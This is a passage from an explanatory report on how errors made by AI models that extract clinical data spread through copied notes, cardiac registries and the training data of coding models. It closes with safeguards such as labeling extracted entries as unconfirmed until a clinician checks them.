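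Each copy of a mistaken diagnosis also makes it look better supported, although all the copies come from one error. Clinicians copy a large share of note text, so an error could easily spread this way. It could then lead to unnecessary tests or distort a later treatment decision. A missing entry can persist too, if clinicians assume the list is complete. Software that lists actions for a patient's regular doctor after discharge has the same weakness, since the doctor can't see what it left out.

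Registries can spread errors beyond the hospital. In the cardiac registry study, the model gave about 15 wrong answers per patient and left fewer than two questions per patient unanswered. If people had checked only the unanswered questions, nearly all the wrong answers could have entered the registry. Matheson and colleagues note that registry data support quality reporting, research and submissions to regulators. Correcting the hospital's chart later would not automatically correct the registry or the studies that had already used its data.

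Developers can also train new models on the errors. The hospital codes used to train PLM-ICD include conditions absent from the notes, as Yock and colleagues acknowledge, so a model can learn to add codes without evidence. Models that retrieve past records to help choose codes, as in Mount Sinai's 2025 test, can also repeat old mistakes. That test also told the models how often each diagnosis occurred, so a coding error common in the records would look like a sensible choice. Looking codes up in the official index avoids this particular problem.

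A hospital can limit the spread of errors by labeling extracted entries as unconfirmed until a clinician checks them, and by storing the source passage and model version with each one. Staff who find an error can then search for other entries from the same source and notify any registry that received them. Developers can leave unconfirmed entries out of training data and should never use them as the reference standard for testing the next model.
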